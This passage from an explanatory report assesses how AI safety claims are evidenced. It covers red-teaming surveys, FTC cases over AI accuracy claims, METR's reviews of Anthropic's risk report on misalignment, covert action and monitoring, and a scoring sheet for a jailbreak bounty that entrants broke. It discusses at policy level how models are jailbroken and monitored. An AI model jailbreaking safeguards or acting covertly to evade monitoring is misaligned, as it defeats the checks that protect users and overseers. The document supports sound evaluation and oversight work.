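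Their survey of 104 research papers found a similar imbalance. They separated harms that people disagree about, such as violent images, from harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. Sixty-nine papers studied only the first kind and 19 only the second.

But the same study found that red teaming exposed failures that more systematic tests had missed, in all six cases. The researchers therefore want clearer goals and fuller reports. They ask for at least four things in every report, and later demonstrations have supplied some of them:

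| What a report should contain | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Resources used | Sharma and colleagues published hours and payments for Anthropic's first classifier bounty, and FAR.AI published what its search cost |
| Success against goals set beforehand | FAR.AI and Gray Swan published their criteria and scoring methods |
| Fixes that followed | Anthropic described its new classifier after the Fable 5 dispute but gave no figure for the extra false refusals |
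| Other tests of the same system | Developers publish many, though often on different versions |

The objection that red teaming never stops a release has also weakened a little, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public over its hacking abilities. But that decision was based on what the model could do, not on a failed test of its safeguards. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a launch, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block one.

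Critics and practitioners partly agree that another weakness is too much focus on the model itself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes testers for still concentrating on the model's technical flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, recommends imitating real attacks on the complete system. A bounty limited to a chat window can meet all four of Feffer and colleagues' requirements and still miss a flaw in the software around the model.

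### What US law requires of an advertised claim

In the United States, a developer that advertises a safety result must also comply with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under this law, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapon scanners to schools and other venues. According to Inside Global Tech, the complaint accused Evolv of misrepresenting how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items, compared with ordinary metal detectors. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) described the effectiveness claims as both false and unsubstantiated. These are separate faults, because a company can break the rule by making a claim without evidence, even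 if the claim turns out to be true.

According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student in October 2022. The school made the scanners more sensitive and then had a 50% false alarm rate by its own measure. A claim about detection therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting, just as a claim about jailbreaks needs the rate of false refusals. Evolv settled the case. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* records that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

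Evidence that a tool is accurate on academic essays can't support a claim about its accuracy on all writing. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and, according to the Federal Register (2025), claimed more than 98 percent accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose writing, which an FTC official compared to a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, although it advertised the tool for a broader range of text.

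The final order requires that whenever Workado makes a claim about how well its detectors work, it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim, and that it keeps that evidence. An AI developer could hold its own announcements to at least this standard. If it advertises that a model resists jailbreaks, it should already have tested that model on the subjects, and against the attackers, that customers will take the claim to cover.

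Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about testing and training. US law is more tolerant of vague praise that no reasonable customer would take as fact. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by advertising "98 percent accurate" than by calling its product "world-class", even though only the first claim can be tested.

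### Outside review of a developer's evidence

A public demonstration can test whether a safeguard resists certain attackers, but it can't show whether the developer has turned it on everywhere. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. People attacking the classifiers in bounties during those months could not have discovered this. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026, in a long report on the risks of its models.

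Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much broader argument than any contest could test. Its section on *misalignment*, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The company concluded from these and other claims that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

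METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

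The reviewers accepted the developer's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning. A successful demonstration could not have produced both findings. The reasoning matters for the next model because, if the risk is low because the current model isn't capable enough to do much harm, that is no reassurance about a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they reviewed the company's account of its evidence but did not inspect the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

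In November METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgement about that evidence.

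Some outside evaluations depend even more on the developer. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR did the work unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation.

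In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify cleanly, so investigators should produce new evidence instead of just marking the claims right or wrong. If they publish it, other scientists can also judge the investigators' work, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly reviewer.

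A reviewer can see a developer's internal records but often can't show them to the public. Anyone can watch an open challenge, but it tests only a small part of the developer's argument. A developer could reduce both problems by letting reviewers choose the system and questions for a public challenge and compare the results with the internal records.

### A scoring sheet

The score sheet below covers Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, in which four entrants passed all eight levels. An answer of yes gets 2 points, partly gets 1, and no or unknown gets 0.

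| Question | Anthropic's public challenge | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the organiser identify the exact system, and do customers use the same one? | No. Anthropic named the model but not the exact version, and later deployed different classifiers | 0 |
| 2. Did it make a claim that a result could refute? | No. "Far more effort" has no number | 0 |
| 3. Did it fix the meaning of a break beforehand? | Partly. It set eight levels, but had to rule afterwards on which jailbreaks were universal | 1 |
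| 4. Do the tasks cover the harm in the claim? | Partly. All eight questions concerned chemical weapons | 1 |
| 5. Did skilled attackers have the time, freedom and reward to adapt to the defence? | Partly. They could adapt, but only for a week, and prizes came on the third day | 1 |
| 6. Did comparable attackers also try a weaker system? | No | 0 |
| 7. Did the organiser report all the attempts? | Yes. It gave totals for everyone and for those who passed a level | 2 |
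| 8. Did it report false refusals for the same version? | No | 0 |
| 9. Could someone without a stake check the verdicts? | No. Anthropic judged the winners and kept the conversations private | 0 |
| 10. Did it commit to the test in public before knowing the result? | Yes, and it confirmed the break | 2 |

The total is 7 out of 20, so the challenge provides little evidence about how much protection the classifiers gave. The low score doesn't cast doubt on the break itself, because Anthropic confirmed it despite having strong reasons to deny it.

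A judge should look at the zeros before the total, because a single zero can be decisive. For example, someone choosing a product needs an answer to question 1, however well the organiser did on the other questions. Anthropic could have avoided three of its five zeros by adding a few sentences to its rules that gave the exact version, a numerical prediction and the false refusal rate. Its score would then have been 12, including only one point for question 1 because customers later got different classifiers. Avoiding the other two zeros would have required a second group of attackers and an independent judge.
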